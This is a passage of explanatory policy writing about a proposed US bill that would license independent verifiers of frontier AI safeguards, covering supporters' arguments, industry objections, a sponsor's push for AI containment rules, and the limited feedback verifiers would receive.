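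Supporters argue that licensing suits a field that changes quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers it to writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition would encourage better methods only if developers looked for the most capable verifier. Some may look for the most lenient one instead, which the licensing rules would have to prevent.

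The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the burden of the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft. Giving outsiders access to a model's secrets does create another way for those secrets to leak, although the bill lets developers impose reasonable security rules. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wants it to go further and add requirements on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in September.

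Even a fully independent verifier would lack the frequent feedback that the Claude Code team gets. The team merges so many changes that it soon learns when its reviewer has missed something, and can add the case to its tests. Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier could approve inadequate safeguards for years before an incident exposed the mistake. It would have to learn from smaller incidents and deliberate tests. The bill leaves each verifier to propose its own methods for the government to approve.
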